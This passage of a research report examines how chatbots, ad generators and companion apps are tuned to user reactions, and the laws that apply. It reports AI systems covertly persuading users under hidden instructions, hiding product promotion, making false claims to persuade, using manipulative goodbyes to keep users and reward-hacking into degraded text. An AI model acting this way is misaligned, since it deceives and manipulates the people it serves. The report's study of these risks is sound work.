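The figures on how much voters use these bots come from the vendors. Vector Political told NPR that it had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. Convos messaged more than 1 million voters for a Democratic-aligned group in Wisconsin's Supreme Court race and had more than 10,000 conversations in under three weeks, according to Deseret News (2026). These totals work out to about one conversation per hundred texts for Vector and one per hundred voters for Convos. Vector also says that 5% to 10% of people respond. That seems too high for its totals, unless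 it texted most people several times or doesn't count a single reply as a conversation.

Chris Taylor, the candidate Convos supported in Wisconsin, won by a large margin. The result is weak evidence of the bot's effect, because nobody has compared the voters it texted with similar voters it didn't text.

Campaigns get more from these conversations than a chance to persuade. Convos tells them which questions, concerns and frustrations come up most often. Its Wisconsin bot used Taylor's record and positions along with election details that voters had asked about, so their questions seem to have influenced its material. NPR reports that campaigns use what the bots learn to shape later messages. Higher Ground Labs' *A debrief from Higher Ground's California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* (2026) describes a similar practice in canvassing, where campaigns run records of voter conversations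 through AI to sharpen their targeting. (Higher Ground Labs invests in technology for progressive campaigns.)

Together these accounts describe most of the feedback loop. Staff apparently decide what to do about the reports, and no account describes a bot that learns automatically from voters' replies. Searches in late 2026 found no public study of a campaign bot whose operator updated it using replies from the voters it talked to, so it is unknown whether such updates make a bot more persuasive or teach it to tell voters what they want to hear. A vendor could find out by A/B testing the old bot against the updated one, asking both groups of voters afterwards how they plan to vote, and fact-checking both sets of conversations.

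Counting replies would be a poor substitute, because an insulting text might get more replies than a polite one and still lose votes. The people who reply are also unlikely to be typical, as with the transit riders who press thumbs-down. Vector Political hears only from the small minority of voters who are willing to text back, though Marty Santalucia, a partner at the company, may be right that it is "listening at a scale that campaigns have never listened at before."

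Josh Justice, who runs the texting company Peerly, told NPR that using generative AI to communicate with voters is unethical. He thinks a disclaimer would make it a lot better but would defeat the purpose. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, which works for progressive groups, worries that bots will give false information, or that users will goad them into saying something horrific in the candidate's voice. Both companies sell conventional texting, so they have a commercial reason to criticize the bots, though Rifkin's concern is realistic.

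Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, which helps Democrats with digital marketing, says political texting used to work until campaigns overused it. She says AI is not best used to "rescue channels that people already hate". Even ordinary get-out-the-vote texts raise turnout only slightly, according to Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds*.

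Campaigns have adopted the technology despite such doubts. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, 2026) that he was "personally pretty against AI" but used texting bots to make more voters feel listened to. Republicans are adopting AI faster. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that their strategists use it to track opinion on social media and simulate how voters will react to events. One operative expects AI agents to start phoning voters.

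### How far a conversation with AI persuades people

A chatbot can answer a voter's objections, which an ad can't. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) measured how much difference that makes. Two months before the 2024 US presidential election, they had more than 2,300 Americans chat with a bot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. People rated their preference between the candidates on a 100-point scale before and after. David Rand, one of the senior researchers, told Scientific American that the bots moved people by "a couple of percentage points".

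The average presidential ad in Hewitt and colleagues' archive moved vote choice by 0.8 points. The chatbots in Lin and colleagues' study had at least twice that effect. The comparison is reasonable because both studies surveyed people just after they had seen the message. Lin and colleagues found larger effects in similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Their chatbots also moved Massachusetts residents' views on a ballot measure to legalize psychedelics.

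The bots relied mainly on facts and evidence, but some of their claims were wrong. In all three countries, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. An AI fact-checking tool rated the claims' accuracy, according to The Spokesman-Review. The researchers had told the models to be truthful, as a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025) points out, but the instruction didn't prevent these errors.

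*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the British study that found little benefit from personalization, covered more than 700 political topics. Training and prompting that made models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the most persuasive models gave people the most information and also the most misinformation.

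Rand doesn't think the false claims explain the persuasion. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," he told Science News. A more plausible explanation is that a model pushed to produce many claims runs out of good ones. A campaign that trains its bot on changes in opinion could therefore end up with a bot that makes more false claims, even though those claims win no votes. The same may have happened with the sales pitches in *Moloch's Bargain*.

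*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Participants rated a statement about UK policy, argued about it by text with a person or an AI model for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of persuader moved opinions, compared with a non-political chat.

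| Persuader | Change in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practiced against the AI that had beaten them and looked at what it would have said in their place. They then made about 50% more checkable claims per conversation, but their gain in persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance. No person's estimated persuasive effect was higher than the AI's.

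The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and began almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. A text-message bot that keeps its replies to a sentence or two, as Convos advises for the opening message, would lose much of this advantage.

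The AI could also change what people did. It was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. But all these contests were in writing, so they don't show that AI would beat a canvasser in person.

Chatbots may already cost less per persuaded voter than traditional methods. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) summarizes two survey experiments that put the cost at $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The same research found that traditional methods currently reach large numbers of people more effectively.

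### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all these experiments on opinion, researchers recruited people and had them discuss a political subject. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes and it tries to change their minds without telling them.

They built a general-purpose assistant with web search and voice features, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for another eight weeks:

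- For one group, the assistant had secret instructions to argue against the person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was to do so only when the subject fitted naturally, and at most once in a relevant session.
- Another group used an unmodified assistant.
- The last group also used an unmodified assistant, but ended with one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

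The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and because it can come up in conversations about jobs, money or AI. They paid people to have at least ten conversations a week on any subject.

| Measure | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
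| Shift in a hypothetical vote on $1,500 a month | 1 point | 21 points |

The covert effect was barely distinguishable from zero, and the one-point shift in the hypothetical vote could easily be due to chance. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected no effect. The effect of the open conversation was about ten times as large as the covert effect.

The same two models could persuade people in a separate online experiment. One open conversation moved opinions on basic income by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2 and by 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5.

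### Why the effect shrank

One reason is that basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had been in a conversation that mentioned it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even so, 40% of the group never encountered the subject, and the assistant raised it in only about 3.4% of conversations.

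Velez and colleagues' figures allow a rough breakdown of the tenfold gap. Being in the covert group raised a person's chance of hearing the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on those who heard it because of the instructions. This is twice as large but still a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. Among people who had an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the corresponding effect doubled again to 0.14, which suggests that the effect of a brief mention fades quickly. The remaining factor of about 2.6 may reflect how little the assistant said about basic income, a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open version.

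The step based on timing is the weakest. The researchers warn that people who discussed the economy just before the survey may have differed from the rest in other ways. In another result, people whose earlier conversations suggested many openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those with few, yet they were no more persuaded, so repeating a passing remark may not help much.

The experiment could understate what a determined company could do. The researchers deliberately kept the instructions restrained and changed only the system prompt, and participants knew they were in a study. A company could train its model to be more persuasive or raise the subject more often, though it would also be easier to catch. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and people quickly noticed.

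The shortage of openings is mainly a problem for general-purpose assistants. Riders who ask the transit agency's chatbot why the fare went up have already raised the agency's subject, so the chatbot wouldn't have to wait for a chance to bring it up. In this respect, their conversations are closer to the open ones.

Campaign bots fall somewhere in between. Voters who text back have agreed to talk about the election, but very few voters reply. If each of the 10,000 conversations in Wisconsin moved votes by two points, roughly the effect that Rand described for the US presidential election, the bot would have gained about 200 votes. At Hewitt and colleagues' price of $200 per vote, those would be worth $40,000. If each conversation had been as effective as the open one about basic income, the gain would be about 2,100 votes, but most voters have firmer opinions about parties than about basic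 income. At these response rates, campaigns may benefit more from the information voters give the bots than from the bots' attempts to persuade them.

Voters may also start conversations themselves. Polling presented at the Higher Ground event found that 15% of voters planned to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. Velez and colleagues cite figures showing that only about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting. Both figures can be right because someone who uses a chatbot every day might ask it about the ballot only once. For an undecided voter, that one conversation could matter more than eight weeks of passing remarks.

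### What persuasion costs the persuader

People in the covert-instructions group were more likely than those with the ordinary assistant to say that it was biased and trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The differences were small, about 0.11 to 0.13 standard deviations.

Usage didn't fall detectably during the eight weeks, even though users were becoming less inclined to stay. A company that tracked only the number of messages would have missed the problem.

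User ratings might discourage open persuasion sooner. Velez and colleagues took 437 opening messages from the covert conversations and generated new replies under instructions to persuade openly. A publicly available reward model scored the covert replies 0.41 standard deviations higher. If real users also prefer the covert replies, optimizing for their approval would push a chatbot away from open argument and give a company that wanted to persuade people an incentive to be subtle.

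People also judge campaigns for using AI at all. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 Americans and 1,800 Britons to name a political issue that mattered to them. Each person then read about a campaign with the opposite view that wanted to contact them. The descriptions varied in whether the campaign would provide information or try to change the person's mind, and in whether the person would talk to a human campaigner or an AI chatbot.

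The table shows how the persuasive aim and the use of AI changed people's answers on seven-point scales.

| Response | Persuading instead of informing, US / UK | AI instead of a human, US / UK |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to take part | −0.18 / −0.23 | +0.02 / −0.03 |
| Threat to freedom of opinion | +0.87 / +0.79 | +0.19 / +0.27 |
| Acceptable | −0.50 / −0.57 | −0.58 / −0.55 |
| Positive impact | −0.30 / −0.31 | −0.44 / −0.31 |
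| Would avoid future campaign contact | +0.42 / +0.56 | +0.38 / +0.50 |
| Negative view of the organization | +0.38 / +0.40 | +0.55 / +0.48 |

All of these differences are statistically clear except the effects of AI on willingness to take part and, in the US, the effect of persuasion on willingness. Combining AI and persuasion did not provoke the especially strong reaction that Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expected. In Britain, adding AI made less difference to outreach meant to persuade, which people already disliked.

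Participants reacted to a description of a campaign they disagreed with. Voters might be more forgiving of their own side, or of a bot they found useful. Convos says some people have longer conversations when they know they are texting an AI, and it encourages campaigns to disclose this, as a few states require. Its evidence is anecdotal, but it fits the finding that AI didn't make people less willing to take part.

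Willingness to talk is also the only one of the six responses that a campaign can easily see in its logs. A voter who thinks less of a candidate for using a bot may still text back, and the campaign will count the reply as a success.

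## Evidence from advertising, sales and companion apps

Online businesses can count clicks and sales every hour, so the feedback loop is easier to run in commerce than in politics. Several companies have published results from live tests involving hundreds of thousands of people or more. Most of these tests measure the behavior the company wants from its customers.

### Headlines as a precedent

News websites used readers' reactions to choose headlines long before language models could write them. Upworthy, an American site known for stories that spread on social media, commonly had its editors propose 25 headlines for a story. It then showed the most promising ones to randomly chosen visitors and counted the clicks.

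*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) draws on records of 22,743 of these experiments, from January 2013 to April 2015. Filtering out those that didn't vary the headline left 12,448 experiments with about 205 million views. Each compared headlines for the same story, so the results don't simply show that bad news is more interesting.

In relative terms, each negative word in a headline of average length (about 15 words) raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. The average click rate was 1.39%, so one more negative word would add about three clicks per 10,000 views. Upworthy marketed itself as a source of positive news, so its tests favored wording that conflicted with its stated purpose. The effect was small, though, and positive words remained slightly more common than negative ones.

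Upworthy randomized whole headlines, not single words, so negative headlines may have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for, such as how much of the story they gave away. Words associated with sadness raised clicks but words associated with fear lowered them, so "negativity sells" is too simple a summary. Robertson and colleagues add that a click on a negative headline doesn't show that the reader felt worse.

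Click rates fell over the site's life by much more than a change of wording could recover. The researchers suggest the style worked best while it was new. An A/B test can't detect this kind of decline because both versions lose their appeal together.

### Training a model to write ads that get clicks

Facebook advertisers can ask a language model to suggest variations on an ad's text. Meta's first model for this imitated a curated set of ads. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained a replacement, AdLlama, to write text that gets more clicks.

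Many advertisers had already tested several human-written texts with the same image, title and target audience. From these tests, Meta built about 7 million pairs of ads that differed only in their text, and labelled the text with the higher click rate as preferred. It then trained a reward model on the pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. The model picked the text with the higher click rate in about 57% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

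That low figure partly reflects noise in the labels. Meta included texts with as few as 2,000 views. At a 3% click rate, such a text gets about 60 clicks, give or take 8 by chance, so some texts won only by luck. If Facebook's delivery system showed the two texts to different kinds of people, that would have distorted the labels too.

AdLlama learned to maximize

$$J = R_{\text{clicks}} - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) - \alpha \times \text{length}$$

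where the first term is the reward model's score and the second is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. Meta added the length penalty because the model otherwise tended to write ads that were too long. Even so, after enough training the score kept rising while the text became repetitive or irrelevant. To choose a version from before that point, the researchers used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small set of human judgments.

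In the ten-week live test, from February 16 to April 25, 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or an imitation model, and they created about 640,000 ad variations. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click rate (p = 0.0296), or roughly 3.3% instead of 3.1%. AdLlama very probably raised clicks, but the size of the gain is uncertain. The standard error implies a 95% interval from about 0.6% to 13%, and a comparison that doesn't adjust for the advertisers' histories gives a gain of 13%.

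Advertisers with AdLlama also made 18.5% more variations, an average of 19.9 instead of 16.8, although they didn't create more ads. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. But the extra variations also gave Facebook more texts to choose from when it delivered each ad, so some of the extra clicks may have come from that wider choice and not from better writing.

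The researchers acknowledge that clicks stand in for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal. If 3% of viewers click and 2% of those who click buy, 10,000 viewers produce 300 clicks but six sales.

The test measured clicks, views, and the numbers of ads and variations, but not whether the ads were accurate. Advertisers have to select a suggestion before anyone else sees it, and a shopkeeper will usually know whether a watch is waterproof. Advertisers can therefore catch false claims, but they also benefit from the clicks. Since similar training made simulated sales pitches slightly more misleading, Meta would have had good reason to check a sample of the ads for accuracy.

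AdLlama went through only one round of optimization. It learned from old ads written by people, and Meta didn't feed the results of AdLlama's own ads back into training. The researchers suggest doing so next, and propose the same method for customer support and public campaigns on subjects such as vaccination.

### Telling an assistant to sell

An ad usually has a border around it, but a shopping assistant can promote a product in the same voice it uses for honest advice. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured how much that matters. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalog of 5,495, and participants expected to receive the one they picked. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as "sponsored".

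Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to an assistant running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The last column of the table gives the average share of a participant's guesses about promoted books that were correct. Participants who noticed no promotion count as zero.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Identified promoted books |
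|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, plus a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Replacing the search page with a chat made little difference, and almost all of the effect came from the instruction to persuade. The five models did not differ detectably.

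The labels didn't clearly help. The 5.7-point drop could be due to chance, though the data are also compatible with a drop of about 12 points, which would still have left the assistant with most of its influence. The comparison is a little weaker because the people who saw labels took part a few weeks after the group without them.

The assistants rarely made false claims to promote the sponsored books, so checking their claims one at a time would have revealed few problems. They wrote an average of 67 more words about each sponsored book than about each of the others, and praised it more warmly. They described the alternatives flatly or added caveats. Users were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the assistant played down the alternatives more, although the researchers didn't vary this experimentally.

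Afterwards, participants could trade their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear difference between the groups, so people who had been persuaded seemed to value their choice about as much as anyone else. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the trade again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups, compared with 1 point in the search group. The 5-point drop equals roughly one in seven of those who had first kept their book, though Salvi and colleagues call it modest.

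Participants chose a free book in a single session. People spending $800 on a laptop would probably be more careful, and they could look up reviews, which the researchers asked participants not to do. On the other hand, a real advertiser could promote products that suit the customer instead of random ones.

The researchers in this experiment wrote the prompts themselves and didn't use people's reactions to optimize them. But a shop that A/B tested the same prompts and counted sponsored sales would choose the persuasive one. The shop wouldn't see the problem in its satisfaction scores, since people in every chat group rated the experience higher than people who used the search page did.

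### Selling agents in live shops

On Taobao Live, a Chinese livestream shopping service, a computer-generated host answers viewers' questions aloud while it presents products. *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company updates the host. A language model groups the host's failures and proposes changes to the host's instructions, and a developer tests the changes and decides whether to keep them. In one series of updates, the first raised accuracy from 82% to 92% but left many answers less useful than they should have been, which the second fixed. Two more updates added rules for rare cases but made the answers worse, so the team went back to the second.

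In the live test, about 1.58 million visitors got the old system and 395,000 got the new one. Those who got the new system viewed 0.91% more product pages each. The evidence for this gain is weak because the company's dashboard recorded only one day with a statistically significant difference, and the report gives no p-value or confidence interval. The two systems also differed in several ways, so the test can't show which change helped. More page views may not mean better answers either, since a visitor may open a product page because the host's answer was unclear.

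The team checked accuracy outside the live test, using an AI judge it had calibrated against human ratings. The judge reviewed the retrained model's answers to 978 questions from real livestreams and rated 95.8% of them accurate. It marked down false promises and unsupported product claims.

Alibaba's international shopping business rejected clicks as the main reward for training its assistant to suggest follow-up questions, which shoppers can tap. Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quality Over Clicks* that the new product had too few clicks to learn from, and that clicks might favor attractive but misleading suggestions. They instead had a language model score each suggestion on whether the assistant could answer it, whether it was factually sound, and whether it moved the conversation forward. They multiplied the scores, so a tempting question about a nonexistent feature gets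 no reward if its factual score is zero.

In live use, the final version brought in 8.47% more orders than a baseline and 12.81% more in total sales value. A company can evidently increase sales without rewarding clicks. But the baseline appears to have learned from the same quality scores, so the test doesn't show that rewarding quality sells more than rewarding clicks. The main results also lack p-values.

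### Companion apps and goodbyes

Companion apps offer AI characters for friendship, romance or emotional support. Many earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or ads, so they benefit when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied what these apps do when a user tries to leave.

The researchers tested six popular apps with 200 conversations each. GPT-4o wrote the user's side of the chats, and after four exchanges the simulated user said goodbye with a message from a prepared list. The abstract calls these "real farewells", but only the apps' replies were real. Two of the researchers checked those replies for emotional manipulation.

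| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five is 37.4%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others were to imply that leaving would hurt the character, or to hint at something the user would miss. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, shows that a companion doesn't have to use these tactics.

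One experiment then tested the effect on 1,161 adults, who chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye and got one of six replies. After a neutral reply, they sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for 16 seconds. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they sent 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. The paper's headline figure of up to 14 times more messages comes from this comparison, and is so large partly because hardly anyone answered the neutral reply. Participants who got one of the other four tactics sent between 0.9 and 1.6 messages on average.

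Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, while the more forceful replies drew some people into arguing. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Among 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three-quarters said again that they wanted to leave, and many were just being polite. In a separate experiment, the curiosity message worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen.

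In the last experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and said how they would react. A character that begged the user to stay, or grabbed the user's arm, made people more inclined to quit the app and warn others. The curiosity message didn't have either effect, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that tested farewells by counting messages would therefore choose the curiosity message, and a survey about quitting wouldn't give the company a reason to stop using it.

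None of this shows that optimization produced the messages. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the messages came from training for engagement, developers' instructions or a side effect of fine-tuning. A model could also have picked up clingy behavior from fiction. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters, so users' taste for drama may have played a part. Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* shows that at least one company trains AI characters for engagement, but it isn't evidence about these apps. Settling the question would require the companies' training records or A/B test results.

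### Ads inside assistants

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026. Ad revenue reached a rate of $1 billion a year in less than 200 days, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by October more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the ads were available in 89 countries.

OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* states that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and that every ad carries a label and appears separately from the answer. The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent* reports that Sam Altman also promised that OpenAI would not take money to influence answers and would keep conversations private from advertisers. Free-tier users can turn ads off in exchange for fewer daily messages.

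OpenAI matches ads in ChatGPT to the topic of the current chat and to past chats. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a language model works out what the user wants over several turns, runs an auction among advertisers and places the ad. Reactions to earlier ads may also affect the choice. ShiftArray's blog post *How OpenAI Serves Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says that OpenAI may use a person's history with ads if they allow personalization. Users can dismiss an ad, give feedback on it, ask why they are seeing it and delete their ad data, according to *ChatGPT begins testing ads while keeping answers independent and conversations private*.

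Ad formats and ad measurement are changing quickly. In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was testing ads that appear while ChatGPT is still working on a reply (Schoon, 2026, *ChatGPT is adding new ads*). The same day, it announced more measurement tools and partnerships for attribution (working out which ad led to which sale) (OpenAI, 2026, *Building advertising for the way people use AI*). Better attribution would let advertisers optimize for purchases, the signal that was too sparse for AdLlama.

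If OpenAI keeps its promise, the separation should protect users much better than the labels do, because the assistant in the book experiment had little influence until it promoted books in its own words.

But the promise is about advertisers' influence on answers, and a company that sells ads also earns more when people use its product more. If OpenAI selected a model because users came back daily, as they did with the sycophantic GPT-4o update, that model could bring in more ad revenue even if no advertiser influenced its answers. OpenAI could test whether it meets its stated aim of not optimizing for revenue by keeping a random group of free users without ads and publishing how the answers they get and their habits compare with those of free users who see ads.

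Some of OpenAI's rivals have made the absence of ads a selling point. In *Advertising in AI Chatbots*, written for an advertising trade body, Snyder recalls that the company's biggest competitors ran Super Bowl commercials presenting ads as a threat to chatbots' integrity.

### What the sales figures leave out

A sale is a better proxy than a click, but it can still be bad for the buyer. Suppose the transit agency's chatbot starts selling monthly passes for $99. Single rides cost $2.75, so a pass breaks even at 36 rides. A rider who makes 20 trips a month would have spent $55 on single tickets and loses $44 by buying the pass, but the purchase still counts as a success in the sales figures. The agency could measure the harm from its own ticket data by checking what share of the chatbot's customers would have paid less without a pass.

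Returns can reverse the result of a test. If an assistant raises orders by 8% but the return rate goes from 10% to 17%, customers keep slightly fewer products than before, because 1.08 × 0.83 is less than 0.90. The reported results of AdLlama's test and the two Chinese ones don't include returns. To count returns, a company has to keep tracking both groups after the test ends, since people may take weeks to send something back.

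Effects on trust are harder to measure. If misleading ads from one group of advertisers make people warier of all ads on Facebook, clicks fall for the other group too, so comparing the groups doesn't reveal the loss. To detect it, Facebook would have to randomize whole cities or countries, or survey its users over several years.

Accuracy is the easiest of the four to add, though it takes a large sample. A company would have to check about 2,000 replies from each version to be fairly sure of detecting a rise from 4% to 6% in a selling agent's rate of wrong answers. Reading 4,000 replies would take a person weeks, but a calibrated AI judge like Taobao's could check most of them.

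## Laws and proposals to govern the loop

No major law regulates the feedback loop as a whole. Each existing rule covers one step, such as collecting conversations, setting a system's aim, sending the message or running the experiment. Legislators mostly wrote these rules with other problems in mind. An ordinary deployer like the transit agency could probably run the whole loop without breaking any of them.

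### Reusing conversations

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, and conversation logs contain a lot of it. An organization needs a legal ground for each use of such data. To reuse data for a new purpose without asking for consent, it generally has to show that the new purpose is compatible with the original one. If the transit agency were in the EU, it could easily justify reading its logs to find out why the chatbot quotes last year's student fare. It would have more trouble justifying a reward model that learns from the same logs which explanation calms which rider, because people asking about a ticket wouldn't expect that.

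Companies that train on user data often rely on "legitimate interests", a legal ground that weighs the company's reasons against people's rights. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, accepted in a December 2024 opinion that this ground can cover AI training, but only after a case-by-case assessment. Public authorities can't use it for their official tasks, so the agency would have to argue that retraining is necessary for running the transit service. People also often tell chatbots about sensitive matters such as their health and political opinions, and using that data usually requires explicit consent.

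These rules have had some effect. In October 2025, Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose their content and ads, but not in the EU, Britain or South Korea. Earlier that year, Italy's privacy regulator imposed a €5 million fine on Luka, the company behind the companion app Replika, partly for lacking a valid legal ground to process users' data.

The GDPR also requires fairness. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that organizations may not handle data in unexpected or misleading ways, and that regulators count some manipulative design as a violation. But the GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information, and the loop can run on totals. Once the agency reduces its logs to "version B, 5.6% thumbs-up", it can use that result to rewrite the message for every rider.

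The EU AI Act leaves another gap for sentiment analytics. It bans most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools and requires a notice elsewhere, but it defines emotion recognition as inferring feelings or intentions from biometric data. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) notes that this excludes inferences from written text but includes inferences from the way someone types. So the agency needs no notice under this rule for software that finds anger in the text of a complaint, but it would probably need one for software that detects anger in a caller's voice.

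China has a rule specific to chat logs, but it covers only services that offer continuing emotional interaction, such as AI companions. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a provider needs separate consent before it trains a model on sensitive personal information from conversations. The provider must also let users copy and delete their chat history.

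Political campaigns in Europe face tighter limits than most deployers. The EU regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 10, 2025, covers messages from parties and candidates, including those they produce themselves. A campaign may use personal data to target online ads only if it collected the data directly from the person, who must have explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. Even then, the campaign may not build profiles from sensitive data such as ethnicity, health or political opinions. A bot that noted a voter's illness and used it to choose its next argument could well break this rule, although it is unclear how far the regulation applies to a conversation the voter chose to join.

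The regulation does not cover the simplest version of the loop, in which a party tests ten messages on random samples of people, without using profiles, and sends the winner to everyone. Judging by the experiments on targeting, this would often achieve most of the persuasive benefit.

The regulation also led Google and Meta to stop carrying political ads in the EU when it came into effect. This probably hurts small parties most, since large ones can reach voters through their members and the press. Exempting small campaigns from the paperwork wouldn't solve the problem unless the platforms also started carrying political ads again.

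### What a system may aim for

Article 5 of the AI Act bans some manipulative systems outright. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which are not binding, break the ban into four conditions that must all hold:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
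3. The techniques aim to distort people's behavior, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. As a result, people decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. That behavior causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Despite the word "purposefully", no human has to intend the manipulation. The European Commission's example is a system that learns manipulative techniques because they "game" training on human feedback. Williams and colleagues produced such a system using simulated users. Incidental manipulation is excepted if the provider has taken appropriate precautions against likely significant harm. A company that trained on thumbs-up ratings and never checked what the model had learned would struggle to use that exception.

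The ban covers providers and deployers, and fines go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each EU country decides whether and how much it can fine its own public bodies, so a European transit agency might face no fine. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to the national authority.

The ban has applied since February 2025, but Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office gained enforcement powers only on August 2, 2026. These powers cover the rules on prohibited practices and the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models. The office can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and require corrections. An investigator with those powers could look for behavior too rare for outsiders to find.

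The harm condition rules out most of the cases in this report. A chatbot that encouraged susceptible people to take drugs would probably meet it. A fare explanation that omits the budget shortfall would not, even if it changed one in ten riders' opinion of the fare rise. The monthly pass is a harder case. If the agency's chatbot sold the $99 pass to 50,000 people who each lost $44 a month, they would lose $2.2 million a month in total. The Commission counts the scale of the harm, but as the Future of Privacy Forum explains, the effect on individuals must also be significant. A feedback loop typically has small effects on very many people, which the ban handles poorly.

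Politics may fall outside the ban for a similar reason. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that profiling for political targeting could significantly affect citizens without causing them "significant harm". The guidelines also allow lawful persuasion, which DLA Piper summarizes as presenting arguments or information that appeal to reason and emotions while explaining the system's objectives and functioning. Few chatbots explain their objectives, so more systems might fall short of that description than escape the ban through the harm condition, but the ban applies only to systems that fail all four tests.

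EU consumer law has a lower threshold. A practice can be unfair if it is likely to influence an average consumer's decision to buy, whether or not it causes significant harm. This law would be a better basis for a complaint about the monthly pass, but it covers only commercial decisions. The average consumer is also an awkward standard for a message that a model wrote for one person.

### Rules for companion chatbots

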